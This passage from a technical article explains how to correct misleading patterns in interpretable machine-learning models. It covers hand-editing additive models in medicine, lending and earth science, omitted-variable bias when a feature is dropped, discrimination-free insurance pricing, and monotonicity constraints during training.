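The curve also dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F, which the physician suspected was an effect of treatment. Doctors may give a feverish child medicine to lower the temperature and wait to see whether it works, so any sepsis treatment comes too late to be counted in the model. Children in this range would then look healthier than they were. The physician levelled this dip, which is the sepsis model's closest parallel to the asthma pattern. The curve had several more small dips between 104 and 105.5°F, and the physician removed them by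 making it monotone, explaining: "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." The fear was that a child might die because his temperature fell in one of the dips. However, isotonic regression removes dips partly by lowering the bumps beside them, so some children's scores may have fallen.

Where breathing was faster than normal for the child's age, the curve went up and down but also had a long flat stretch. The flat stretch covered rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a lung infection. These children breathe fast but usually don't need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have erased that pattern, so the physician chose isotonic regression, which kept most of the flat stretch.

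The blood pressure edits depended on whether a false alarm or a missed case was worse. The predicted risk rose as pressure fell below normal, but dropped again for the lowest readings. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age, and most of those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician still levelled the curve so that these readings counted as high risk, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case of sepsis. For the same reason, the physician kept a sudden rise in risk at very high pressures, which probably also came from errors. Wang and colleagues say they would have edited differently if false alarms had been the greater danger, as in prostate cancer screening.

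Their paper gives no AUC for the edited sepsis model. They wrote that a large hospital would adapt the model for use and that they would study its performance there over time. *In Vivo Performance of a Machine Learning Model Predicting Pediatric Sepsis* (2023) evaluates a model that a hospital used to screen children for sepsis on arrival. This study could be the promised follow-up, but no link between the two models has been confirmed, so it is not yet evidence about the edits.

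### Seven data scientists and one curve

Wang and colleagues also tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists (four from finance, two from healthcare and one from media). Each spent about an hour with a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. They rated the program an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment. They had been recruited through the website of a software package for additive models, so they were probably keener on such tools than most of their colleagues. The researchers did not measure whether the participants' edits improved lending decisions.

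The study did show that people already correct models in other ways. All seven participants had come across patterns in their models at work that made no sense to them. One removed features whose curves looked wrong, and another retrained the model with different settings until it learned the expected trends. A third had written software that automatically smoothed curves and made them monotone, and said this improved the models' accuracy in use. Some had to make such changes because lenders must explain refusals to applicants.

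The participants disagreed most clearly about people with little debt. The model's predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8% and then fell. Five of the seven thought it was reasonable for someone with no debt to score worse than someone with a little, since people without debt may have no experience of repaying loans.

Two of those five raised the score for low debt anyway. One said that other features, such as the number of accounts, already covered inexperience, and the other did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt. A third was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked a finance expert first. A fourth kept the trend and only smoothed out small bumps. The researchers had suggested raising this part of the curve as a practice task, so the two who did it may have been partly following instructions.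 Even so, people who agreed about what the pattern meant ended up with different models.

One participant thought retraining a model was more "objective" than changing it by hand. Another liked the program but worried that anyone could now add whatever relationship they wanted. A developer who retrains with different settings until the curve looks right is also making a choice, and leaves less of a record than a list of edits with reasons.

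### Edits outside medicine

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give scores before and after experts changed an additive model.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake ground movement | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| | AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| | Sites wrongly predicted to move | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Storm-cloud detection | Share of labelled pixels found | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| | Share of detections that were correct | 0.519 | 0.487 |
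| Wind farm control | Fit to the original controller (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| | Average cost (euros per megawatt per 15 minutes) | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Hsiao and colleagues studied lateral spreading, in which an earthquake weakens wet soil and the ground slides sideways, often towards a river. They had records of 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Their model predicted less spreading where groundwater was very close to the surface. Engineers expect the opposite, because shallow groundwater soaks more of the soil. Only 21 training sites had groundwater within 0.7 metres of the surface, and only two of them had spread.

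The researchers fitted a smooth monotone curve to the parts of the groundwater curve that they trusted and replaced the original with it, then did the same for shaking. They replaced the curve for distance from the river with a single step. They also edited the terms for pairs of these features. On the test sites, the changes corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. Most of the new errors were false alarms, and the share of sites where the model missed real spreading fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%.

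Unlike the asthma patients, the ground had received no treatment, so the sites that did not spread really were safe in that earthquake. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected them. If so, the original model should predict better in Christchurch, where the soil is the same, and the edited one might do better where the soil is different, but they tested it only in Christchurch. The original model correctly predicted that one test site, 90 metres from a river, would not spread despite strong shaking. The edited model got that site wrong, but they still prefer its reasoning because it agrees with physics. Someone deciding where to build would need evidence from a second earthquake to support that preference.

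Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, wanted to find overshooting tops in satellite images, which are domes of cloud that push up above a storm and often accompany severe weather. They had no labels for overshooting tops, so they trained a model on radar labels for convection, the rising air that produces the tops but covers a much wider area. They then edited the model to detect the tops instead, by flattening a spike in the brightness curve that came from small low clouds and dark areas, and by giving more weight to rough cloud texture.

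The edited model found twice as much of the labelled convection, but a slightly smaller share of its detections were correct. Neither figure shows whether it got better at finding overshooting tops, and a perfect detector of those tops would miss most of the labelled area. The edits also more than doubled the number of pixels the model flagged, from 28,850 to 63,179. Lowering the unedited model's cut-off would have increased its detections too, and Mitchell and colleagues do not compare the two approaches. They warn that editing can cause overfitting. When they adjusted the curves too finely to fit particular images, performance got worse. They advise making general changes while looking at the training data, and checking them on a separate set of images.

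In the wind farm study, the experts changed which terms the model had and then retrained it, rather than editing its finished curves. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) started from a neural network that decides when a Belgian offshore wind farm should produce more or less than it had promised the grid. They trained an additive model to imitate the network, then dropped or replaced terms that a market expert could not justify to the grid operator. The expert version had one single-feature term and six two-feature terms, compared with five and ten in the full version.

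Unlike the other two studies, this one measured the results of the decisions, in a simulation built on real data. The expert version cost 0.63 euros, or 0.58 when trained to focus on the most valuable decisions, compared with 0.36 for the version without the correction. The simple price rule that the industry often uses cost much more, at 1.47 euros. So the correction made the decisions more costly for the wind farm's operator, who would be paying extra for a model they can explain.

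The study also shows why an expert should investigate an odd curve before smoothing it. The controller cut production more sharply when the price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour than at prices just outside that range. Bruninx and colleagues had expected the response to grow steadily as prices fell. They checked and found that prices in that range were more likely to stay negative until the final settlement, so the sharp cut was sensible and making the curve monotone would have removed a useful pattern.

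### What an edit cannot fix

Some problems arise before training, and whether an edit can fix them depends on how someone filled in the missing values. The pneumonia database, for example, stored normal heart rates as zero, which left a gap in the normal range. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found that a model trained on these records added a constant 0.22 to the risk score across the gap, so it would rate a patient with a recorded normal heart rate as being at raised risk. They lowered the score there to match that of patients recorded as zero. This edit doesn't change accuracy on the test set, which has no patients in the gap, but it will lower the risk scores of patients with normal heart rates once a hospital starts recording those rates.

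The same method fails for a measure of lung function in another dataset, from intensive care. Doctors had skipped the measurement for 60% of patients, mostly because their breathing seemed fine, and someone had filled the gaps with the average of the recorded values, 323.6. A value that low is a sign of impaired lungs, since healthy patients score around 1,000. The risk curve therefore drops sharply at 323, where a large group of fairly healthy patients is mixed with a few who are really ill. Chen and colleagues point out that no edit can give both groups the right risk, because the curve has only one height at each value. The developer has to give missing values their own code in the data and retrain the model.

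Pair terms, which combine two features, create another difficulty. Deleting a model's single term for asthma leaves in place any term for asthma and age together. Pair terms are also fitted to correct errors in the original single curves, and they keep making the same corrections after someone changes those curves. Mitchell and colleagues left all three of their pair terms unchanged. Hsiao and colleagues edited some of theirs. They added together two corrected single curves and used the sum wherever the original pair term differed from it by more than 40% of its range. But they did not edit the most influential term in their model, which combined elevation with the strength of shaking, because nobody knew what it should look like.

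Hand editing also depends on someone looking at every term. A doctor can review the 46 features and ten pairs of the pneumonia model in an afternoon. A model with 2,000 features has 2,000 single curves and almost two million possible pairs. Sorting the terms by importance is only a limited help. GAM Changer opens with the feature that has the largest average contribution, but a rare condition has a low average even if its term is dangerous for the few people who have it. Images are harder still, because a single pixel means little on its own. Mitchell and colleagues could use an additive model only after reducing their satellite images to three numbers for each point.

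Software can find some of the faults. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that looks for sharp spikes at a feature's average value, a sign that someone filled in missing values badly. It flagged four of the 13 measurements in the intensive care data. But it finds only that type of fault, and a smooth curve can also be wrong.

Doctors notice when a curve points the wrong way, but they may not notice when it is too shallow. Suppose intensive care had been less effective in the invented cohort, so that 117 of the 900 treated asthmatics died instead of 45. The model would then predict a 14.7% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. Doctors already believe that asthma raises the risk, so they would see no reason to edit the model, yet the risk for asthmatics without intensive care could still be 30%. A hospital that admitted only patients with a predicted risk above 20% would send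 the asthmatics home.

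## Why not simply leave the feature out?

A developer who distrusts the asthma pattern could delete the asthma column from the records before training. This works well if asthma is unrelated to every other feature. But if other features are correlated with asthma, the model uses them to recover part of the pattern and then underestimates the risk of people who have those features but not asthma.

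### Asthma and wheezing

In an invented group of pneumonia patients, 20% wheeze. Asthma affects 60% of the wheezers and 10% of the other patients, a difference of 50 percentage points. A linear model trained on both features adds 0.4 to the risk score for wheezing and subtracts 0.5 for asthma.

Now the developer removes asthma and trains the model again. Asthma had lowered the wheezers' average score by 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) and the other patients' by 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5). The new model can only attribute this difference of 0.25 to wheezing, so the wheezing coefficient falls to 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. In general,

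new coefficient = old coefficient + (coefficient of the missing feature) × (how much more common that feature is among people with the remaining one).

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The formula is exact for a linear model that minimises squared errors and approximate for one that works in log odds. Collecting data from more patients does not reduce the bias.

If the developer instead trains on both features and deletes the asthma term afterwards, the wheezing coefficient stays at 0.4. Because the term is centred, deleting it gives every patient the average contribution of asthma, which here is −0.1.

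| Risk score for patients with | Both features | Trained without asthma | Asthma term deleted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Wheezing only | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Asthma only | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Both conditions | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Dropping the column does the most harm to patients who wheeze but don't have asthma. Their score falls from 0.40 to 0.10, even though they never received the prompt care that protected the asthmatics. Asthmatics who wheeze get a higher score than before, but not as high as if the developer had deleted the term instead.

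Dropping the asthma column achieves even less when wheezing is more closely correlated with asthma. If everyone with asthma wheezed and nobody else did, the wheezing coefficient would fall to −0.1, and every asthmatic would get the same score as in the original model. A single feature rarely identifies asthmatics that well, but a combination of medicines, earlier admissions and symptoms might. The pattern would also be harder to find, since the model would have no asthma term for a doctor to question.

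The developer could drop the asthmatic patients instead of the asthma column. Nobody left in the data would have asthma, so the wheezing coefficient would stay at 0.4. But this would discard a fifth of the records, and anyone using the model for asthmatics would have to assume that wheezing is as dangerous for them as for everyone else.

Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore advises developers to keep a potentially offending feature during training, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and edit or delete terms after seeing what it learned. As in the earlier cohort, deleting the asthma term removes only the misleading reduction in predicted risk and doesn't show what these patients' risk would be without intensive care.

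### The same idea in economics and insurance

Economists reached a similar method while working on discrimination. Governments and companies are often not allowed to use race, gender or age in a model, but they can use postcodes or credit scores that are correlated with them. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to remove these proxy effects that loses less accuracy than banning the correlated variables. They illustrated it with data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits and requires them to take part in employment and training services (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002, *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*).

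Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, call Pope and Sydnor's procedure essentially the same as their own, which they derive for insurers that may not set prices by gender. Let x stand for the features an insurer may use and d for a protected one. The insurer first trains a model on everything to estimate μ(x, d), the expected claims of a customer with those features. It then sets the price

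h(x) = Σd μ(x, d) P(d),

where P(d) is the share of all customers in group d. In other words, the insurer works out what it would charge this customer as a woman and as a man, and averages the two using the proportions of women and men among its customers.

A model trained without gender also averages the two prices, but it weights them by P(d | x), the shares of women and men among customers with the same features. If most smokers are women, a smoker's price moves towards the women's price. Lindholm and colleagues show this with made-up records in which 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers are women. The table gives the expected number of claims per unit of cover.

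| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.027 |
| Men | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Price from a model without gender | 0.229 | 0.176 | 0.053 |
| Price with gender averaged out | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.016 |

Without gender, the model's surcharge for smoking is 0.053, about twice the real difference between smokers and non-smokers among women and seven times the difference among men. Most of it is there because a smoker is probably a woman, and women claim more. Averaging gender out reduces the surcharge to 0.016. If smokers were mostly men, a model without gender would instead underestimate the cost of smoking.

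The same thing happened when the researchers trained neural networks on 100,000 simulated customers. The networks trained without gender charged smokers more for the costs of giving birth, because 80% of the simulated smokers were women. There is some evidence from real customers too. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* reports that standard models for one motor insurance portfolio would overcharge young members of an ethnic minority, compared with prices that ethnicity did not influence directly or indirectly.

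For an additive model, averaging out a feature is the same as deleting its centred term, provided the feature has no pair terms and the averaging is in log odds. The insurers' formula also works with any other model, including a neural network.

Lindholm and colleagues also give the formula a causal interpretation. Suppose gender affects both smoking and claims, and no unrecorded factor affects both. Then h(x) is the average number of claims the insurer would see if it could make everyone smoke, or make everyone stop. The formula removes the influence of gender even if this assumption is false, but the price then doesn't have this causal meaning.

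### What averaging costs

In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), the same four researchers measured the loss of accuracy on another 100,000 simulated customers, whose true claim rates they knew. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted rates equal the true ones and larger the further apart they are. A neural network that used gender scored 0.2 thousandths. A price that ignored gender scored 6.3 thousandths and one that averaged it out scored 7.9, even though both were calculated with perfect knowledge of the claim rates. An insurer that may not charge by gender therefore has to accept most of the loss anyway, and averaging gender out makes the loss about a quarter larger than ignoring it does. These proportions could be very different for an insurer with real customers.

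Averaged prices may also add up to the wrong total. In the smoking example, they cover only 110.77 of the customers' 112 claims. To make up the difference, the insurer can add the same amount to every price, raise all prices by the same percentage, or calculate the average as if 48.3% of customers were women instead of the actual 44.8%. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that insurers keep the full model for managing their own risk and use the averaged one only for setting prices.

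Women and men may pay different amounts on average after this correction. In the example, women account for 44.8% of the cover and pay 45.7% of the costs, because more of them smoke and smokers still pay more. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows that prices free of proxy discrimination can fail all of the three most popular tests of fairness between groups.

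### When the feature adds no information

Asthma gives the model information that the other features do not. Khani and Liang (2020) found in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that predictions can get worse even when the removed features add no information to the others.

The reason is a shortage of data. When a model has more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the outcome is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a redundant feature s equals z₁ + αz₂. In the only training example, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is 1 and the outcome is 2. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2².

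Since s contains αz₂, the model with s in effect gives z₂ a weight of α, although z₂ never varied in its training data. The correct weight is 2. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse if α is between 0 and 4, and better if α is below 0 or above 4.

Removing s can affect groups of people differently. Suppose a third feature, z₃, also contributes to the outcome with a weight of 2, and s equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. With s, the model gives z₂ the correct weight but gives z₃ a weight of −2 instead of 2. Without s, it gives both a weight of 0. Removing s therefore makes predictions less accurate for people who differ from one another mainly in z₂ and more accurate for those who differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove that developers cannot tell whether removing s will help or hurt just from how s and the outcome are related. Even if the two are independent in both the training and the test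 data, removing s can raise the error.

They found similar effects in neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise lipstick using 1,000 labelled photos of celebrities, with earrings as the feature to remove.

| Person in the photo wears | Share of photos | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
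| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photos | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Leaving the feature out lowered overall accuracy by only one percentage point, but raised it by 26 points for one group and lowered it by 11 for another. In a test on online comments, removing identity words such as "gay" from a model that detects abuse raised accuracy by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" and lowered it by 40 points on abusive ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether flagging a harmless comment does more harm than missing an abusive one.

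Removing one redundant feature can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that predicted whether people were wearing lipstick, its predictions became more sensitive to whether they were wearing earrings.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, more training data narrowed the accuracy gap between models with and without the redundant feature. For when labels are scarce, Khani and Liang also propose training a model with the feature, using it to label many unlabelled cases, and then training a second model without the feature on all the cases. In the lipstick experiment this brought accuracy back to 83.2%. The method would be a bad choice for the asthma pattern because the second model, trained to imitate the first, would learn to reproduce the asthma discount from wheezing and other features.

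### Where removal after training falls short

Keeping asthma in training protects the wheezing coefficient only from asthma's own effect. If doctors also treated wheezers sooner, the coefficient of 0.4 is already too low, and deleting the asthma term won't raise it. Nor will deleting that term correct the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, or those Caruana adds for a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway. The model may also divide one pattern between two similar features. If the records listed both asthma and inhaler use, training might subtract 0.25 for each, and deleting the asthma term would remove only half of the reduction.

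The developer also has to edit any pair terms that include asthma. Averaging the whole prediction handles such combinations automatically, as it did for smoking, which raised claims more among women than among men. But the model must be able to predict sensibly for every combination. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records which type of college its customers attended. No man has a degree from a girls' college, so the insurer has no data on what such a man would cost. It could stop using education, or assume that the difference between women and men is the same at every college, but it cannot test that assumption.

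Averaging out a protected attribute such as race or gender also raises a legal difficulty, because the insurer must first have recorded it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination*, report that most American states ban insurers from collecting information about characteristics such as race or income. They think such bans do little against a powerful model, which will find less obvious substitutes for the missing information. For example, a model without genetic test results might use membership of a social media page about genetics.

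One alternative Prince and Schwarcz discuss is to let companies use only features that the law has approved. American health insurers covered by the Affordable Care Act, for example, may set prices using only four features: the number of people insured, where they live, their age and whether they smoke. Prince and Schwarcz accept that with so few features, machine learning would have almost no advantage over older statistical methods.

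Lindholm and colleagues' multi-task network reduces the amount of sensitive data an insurer needs. It learns from customers whose protected attributes are known and estimates those attributes for the rest. In the researchers' simulations, it was much more accurate than a model trained only on customers with complete records. The insurer must still collect the information from some people, who may refuse or give false answers.

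Even a company that has the data may not be free to use it. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie describe the mainstream view among American lawyers that using a protected characteristic in an algorithm violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They disagree, because nearly every input to a typical algorithm is correlated with race. Excluding all of these inputs would leave almost nothing to predict with, while excluding only race would leave the others to act as proxies for it. They propose two statistical methods for removing both the direct and the proxy effects of race, and argue that the methods are lawful because they prevent an algorithm from treating people differently by race. *Race-Aware Algorithms* adds that leaving such data out makes it harder for a developer to detect bias in the model.

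## How can a rule be built into training, and what does it cost?

A developer can also correct a model during training by imposing a rule, called a *constraint*, such as "asthma may never lower the predicted risk." The training program then finds the most accurate model that obeys the rule. Editing changes the model after training, and dropping a feature changes the data beforehand.

Ordinary training searches a large set of possible models, H, for the one with the smallest *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. Constrained training searches only C, the models in H that obey the rule. Every model in C is also in H, so

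min L(f) over C ≥ min L(f) over H.

The best constrained model can fit the training data no better than the best unconstrained one. On test data, it should do better if the forbidden pattern was noise, and worse if the pattern was real and other features cannot make up for its loss.

### What a monotone rule does to the asthma pattern

A *monotonicity constraint* requires that the output never falls (or never rises) when one input rises and all the others stay fixed. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write it as

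f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every δ > 0 and every x and z,

where z is the feature in question and x stands for all the other features. Asthma is either 0 or 1, so the rule says that a patient with asthma must get at least as high a risk as an otherwise identical patient without it. Because this has to hold for every x, it also covers combinations such as asthma and old age, which a developer can miss when deleting a single term. But the rule does not compare whole groups. Asthmatics could still have a lower average predicted risk than other patients, for example because they are younger.

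In the invented cohort, the most accurate model that obeys the rule predicts the overall death rate, 10.65%, for everybody. Its Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than the faithful model's, and its AUC falls from 0.517 to 0.5. Like deleting the asthma term, the rule raises asthmatics' predicted risk to just above the hospital's cut-off, but still far below their risk without intensive care, because nothing in the data supports a higher prediction.

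When other features are correlated with asthma, the rule has the same drawback as dropping the asthma column. In the earlier wheezing example, the rule forbids asthma's negative coefficient, so training would set it to zero, the closest permitted value. The wheezing coefficient would then drop from 0.4 to 0.15, just as it did without the column. A stronger rule that required asthma to add at least 0.5 would make this worse. The wheezing coefficient would drop to −0.1, so wheezing would lower the predicted risk.

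### How programs enforce the rule

Wang and Gupta used additive models in which each curve consists of straight lines between 20 points. The points' positions along the feature's range are fixed, and training adjusts their heights. Whenever a small adjustment puts the heights out of order, the program moves them to the nearest set of heights that is in order. This step, called *projection*, resembles isotonic regression on a finished curve, but it happens throughout training, so the other curves can adapt to it.

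*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how three popular programs constrain boosted trees. XGBoost and LightGBM reject any split on a constrained feature that would put the predicted values in the wrong order. They also limit the values further down the tree so that later splits cannot undo the order. CatBoost adjusts the values after each round of training. If no tree's prediction falls as the feature rises, the sum of the predictions cannot fall either.

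In a neural network, the simplest method is to forbid negative weights on every path from the constrained input to the output. If each unit in the network also responds to a higher input with a higher output, raising the constrained input can never lower the prediction. The program can enforce this by projection, which resets any negative weight to zero, or by training an unrestricted number v and using e^v, which is always positive, as the weight. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses such an exponential form and presents the drawback as the need for a larger network. On four datasets, the unconstrained network's results fell between those of a monotone network and those of a monotone network with twice as many internal dimensions.

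A similar method works for the point scores that doctors add up at the bedside. Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, used 14,848 admissions to update a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. Instead of training the points directly, they trained the increase from each level to the next, which could not be negative. The new score had an AUC of 0.811, compared with 0.751 for a version of the old one and 0.818 for unconstrained boosted trees. Monotone rules, whole-number points and a simple sum together account for the 0.007 loss relative to the trees.

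One measurement, blood pressure, was left unconstrained. The database stored each patient's most abnormal reading, which could be dangerously low or high, so a rule in either direction would have been wrong.

### Google's experiments in 2020

Wang and Gupta wanted to stop models from penalising people for things that should count in their favour. They compared additive models with and without monotone rules on three datasets.

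| Prediction | Features | Rules | Training score without → with rules | Test score without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam (accuracy) | 2 | 2 | 94.93% → 94.90% | 94.89% → 94.97% |
| Credit card default (accuracy) | 2 | 1 | 82.07% → 82.06% | 81.55% → 81.60% |
| Credit card default (accuracy) | 24 | 6 | 82.44% → 82.35% | 82.02% → 80.86% |
| Success of school funding appeals (AUC) | 2 | 2 | 0.520 → 0.514 | 0.517 → 0.518 |
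| Success of school funding appeals (AUC) | 28 | 2 | 0.752 → 0.751 | 0.746 → 0.746 |

All five training scores fell slightly, as expected when training has a smaller set of models to choose from. Three of the test scores rose slightly, one stayed the same and one fell.

The bar exam models used only a student's college grades and score on the law school admission test. Without rules, a neural network sometimes rated worse students higher. Among students with an admission score of 15, it rated those with a grade average of 2.7 above those with 3.5. Wang and Gupta suspected overfitting where the data contained few students, but noted that clean data could also produce such a pattern. A large university might give all its students a 2.7, and the model's predictions for that grade would then reflect how good that university's students were.

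The credit data covered 30,000 card users in Taiwan. The model with two features predicted a lower risk of default for people who were five or six months behind on their payments than for people who were two or three months behind. This pattern came from very few people, since only 122 in the training data were at least three months behind, and they were spread over several lengths of delay. If 10 out of 20 people with the same delay default, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 70%.

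So the pattern was probably noise. It might have been real, for instance if people that far behind on their payments had usually agreed a repayment plan with the bank, but 122 cases are too few to tell. The rise in test accuracy from 81.55% to 81.60% doesn't settle the question either, because a test set of 6,000 would contain only about 35 such people and the rise amounts to three more correct predictions.

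At least part of the fall in test accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86% was probably real. Wang and Gupta attribute it to the randomness of the sample, because training accuracy hardly changed, but it represents about 70 extra errors among 6,000 people. If both models were tested on the same people, the choice of people would be a likely explanation only if the models gave different predictions for roughly 1,250 of them, a fifth of the total. Koklev later found a small but statistically significant loss of AUC on the same data with all three boosting programs, although with nine rules instead of six.

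The rules may explain this. The larger model had a separate feature for how far behind each person was in each month from April to September. Suppose two people are equally far behind in September, but one was further behind in April. That person has been catching up, which may be a good sign. The model could use this information only by letting a longer delay in April lower the predicted risk, which the rules forbid.

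These experiments show that developers can often impose sensible rules with little loss of accuracy, but they provide limited evidence about the loss from correcting an association that is faithful to the data. Wang and Gupta warn that accuracy may fall if the training and test data share a bias. Their example is a model that learns to score experienced job applicants lower because the people who scored past applicants discriminated by age.

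### Credit models with a measurable cost

Koklev's study shows more clearly how monotone rules affect performance, by comparing models with and without them on five public datasets. In the table, the changes are percentages of the unconstrained model's score, and the ranges cover the three boosting programs. The last column shows XGBoost's results when Koklev reversed every rule, for example by requiring that a higher income never lower the predicted risk.

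| Dataset | Training cases | Features with rules | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUC with rules reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% | about 4% |
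| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% | 2.5% |

In the Polish data, rules can hurt the predicted probabilities much more than the ranking. A bank that only needs to know which firms are riskiest might accept losing 2 or 3% of its AUC, but a Brier score that is 13% worse would matter more to a bank that sets interest rates from the probabilities. Koklev suggests that 41 rules were too many for a dataset of this size. The rules may also have been wrong for some of the features. Reversing their directions hurt performance only about 1.6 times as much as using the intended ones, which could mean that, for many features, risk rises over one part of the range and falls over another.

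Koklev's rules came from economic reasoning, but they mostly agreed with the data because Koklev checked their directions against the training data and left out features with mixed evidence. A rule against a faithful association contradicts a pattern that is really in the data. The experiment with reversed rules is therefore the closer comparison, and in that experiment AUC fell by 2.5% to 21.2%.

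Koklev recommends reconsidering any rule that reduces accuracy about as much as a reversed rule does. This is good advice for a lender who trusts the data, but a developer who followed it with the pneumonia records might discard the asthma rule because it contradicts the pattern it was meant to correct.

### Why a rule against the data can still look free

In some medical studies, rules have had no downside even when they contradicted the data. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studied 435 patients from a British trial of early bladder cancer. The cancer came back in 45.1% of patients with the least advanced stage but only 28.4% of those at the next stage. Another British trial had the same pattern. The researchers think the most likely reason is that doctors treated the more advanced cancers more aggressively, although they could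 not separate the effect of treatment from that of severity. This makes the bladder cancer pattern one of the closest known parallels to the asthma pattern.

An unconstrained boosted-tree model learned the pattern. Raising a patient's stage by one level, with everything else unchanged, lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of cases. The researchers then trained the model with seven monotone rules from published guidelines, for stage and six other features. With the rules, raising the stage did not lower the predicted risk in any case. The AUC was 0.723 with the rules and 0.718 without them, a difference well within chance.

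Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, offers a short proof that helps explain this. If a model ignores a feature completely, its output neither rises nor falls with that feature, so it obeys any monotone rule about it. The set of constrained models therefore includes every model that ignores the constrained features, and the best constrained model is at least as good as the best of those. In other words,

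0 ≤ cost of the rules ≤ cost of dropping the constrained features.

If the other features can replace the constrained ones, dropping the constrained features reduces accuracy only slightly, and so does any rule about them, whether right or wrong. The inequality applies to the best possible model in each set. Trained models rarely reach that optimum, so their order on test data can differ by chance.

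Kriuk tested this on 26,681 records of fires, with a model that classified each one as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire. The rules restricted how temperature, humidity, wind and rain could affect the prediction. When the model also had each fire's coordinates, the rules lowered its score by 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the coordinates, they lowered it by 0.347, about seven times as much. Location is closely related to climate, so a model with the coordinates depended less on the weather data. A small drop in score may therefore mean only that the model had other ways to make the same predictions.

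This seems to be what happened with bladder cancer. After constrained training, stage ranked 17th in importance out of 18 features. Abbas and colleagues write that the rules suppressed the effect of stage instead of reversing it, and that the model regained its accuracy by using the 11 features without rules. They consider this safer than a model that treats advanced cancer as a good sign, because that pattern may not hold in hospitals that treat patients differently.

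But a doctor using the corrected model would get nearly the same prediction for two patients who differed only in stage, even if the more advanced cancer is more dangerous without aggressive treatment. Some of the 11 features may also reproduce part of the old pattern, as wheezing did for asthma. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out features that combined stage with other information. The sample of 435 patients is also too small to rule out a slight loss of accuracy.

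Wang and Gupta's result for school funding has a similar explanation. Their rules covered only two features, the poverty of a school's area and the number of students who would benefit. A model with just these two features had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than guessing, so rules about them probably could not reduce the larger model's accuracy by much.

Rules can also leave accuracy almost unchanged because they are roughly true. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Vallon, Overman and colleagues surveyed five clinicians about which features should always lower a prostate cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years. They turned nine of these, such as age and tumour stage, into monotone rules. Trained on 68,345 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.77 with or without the rules.

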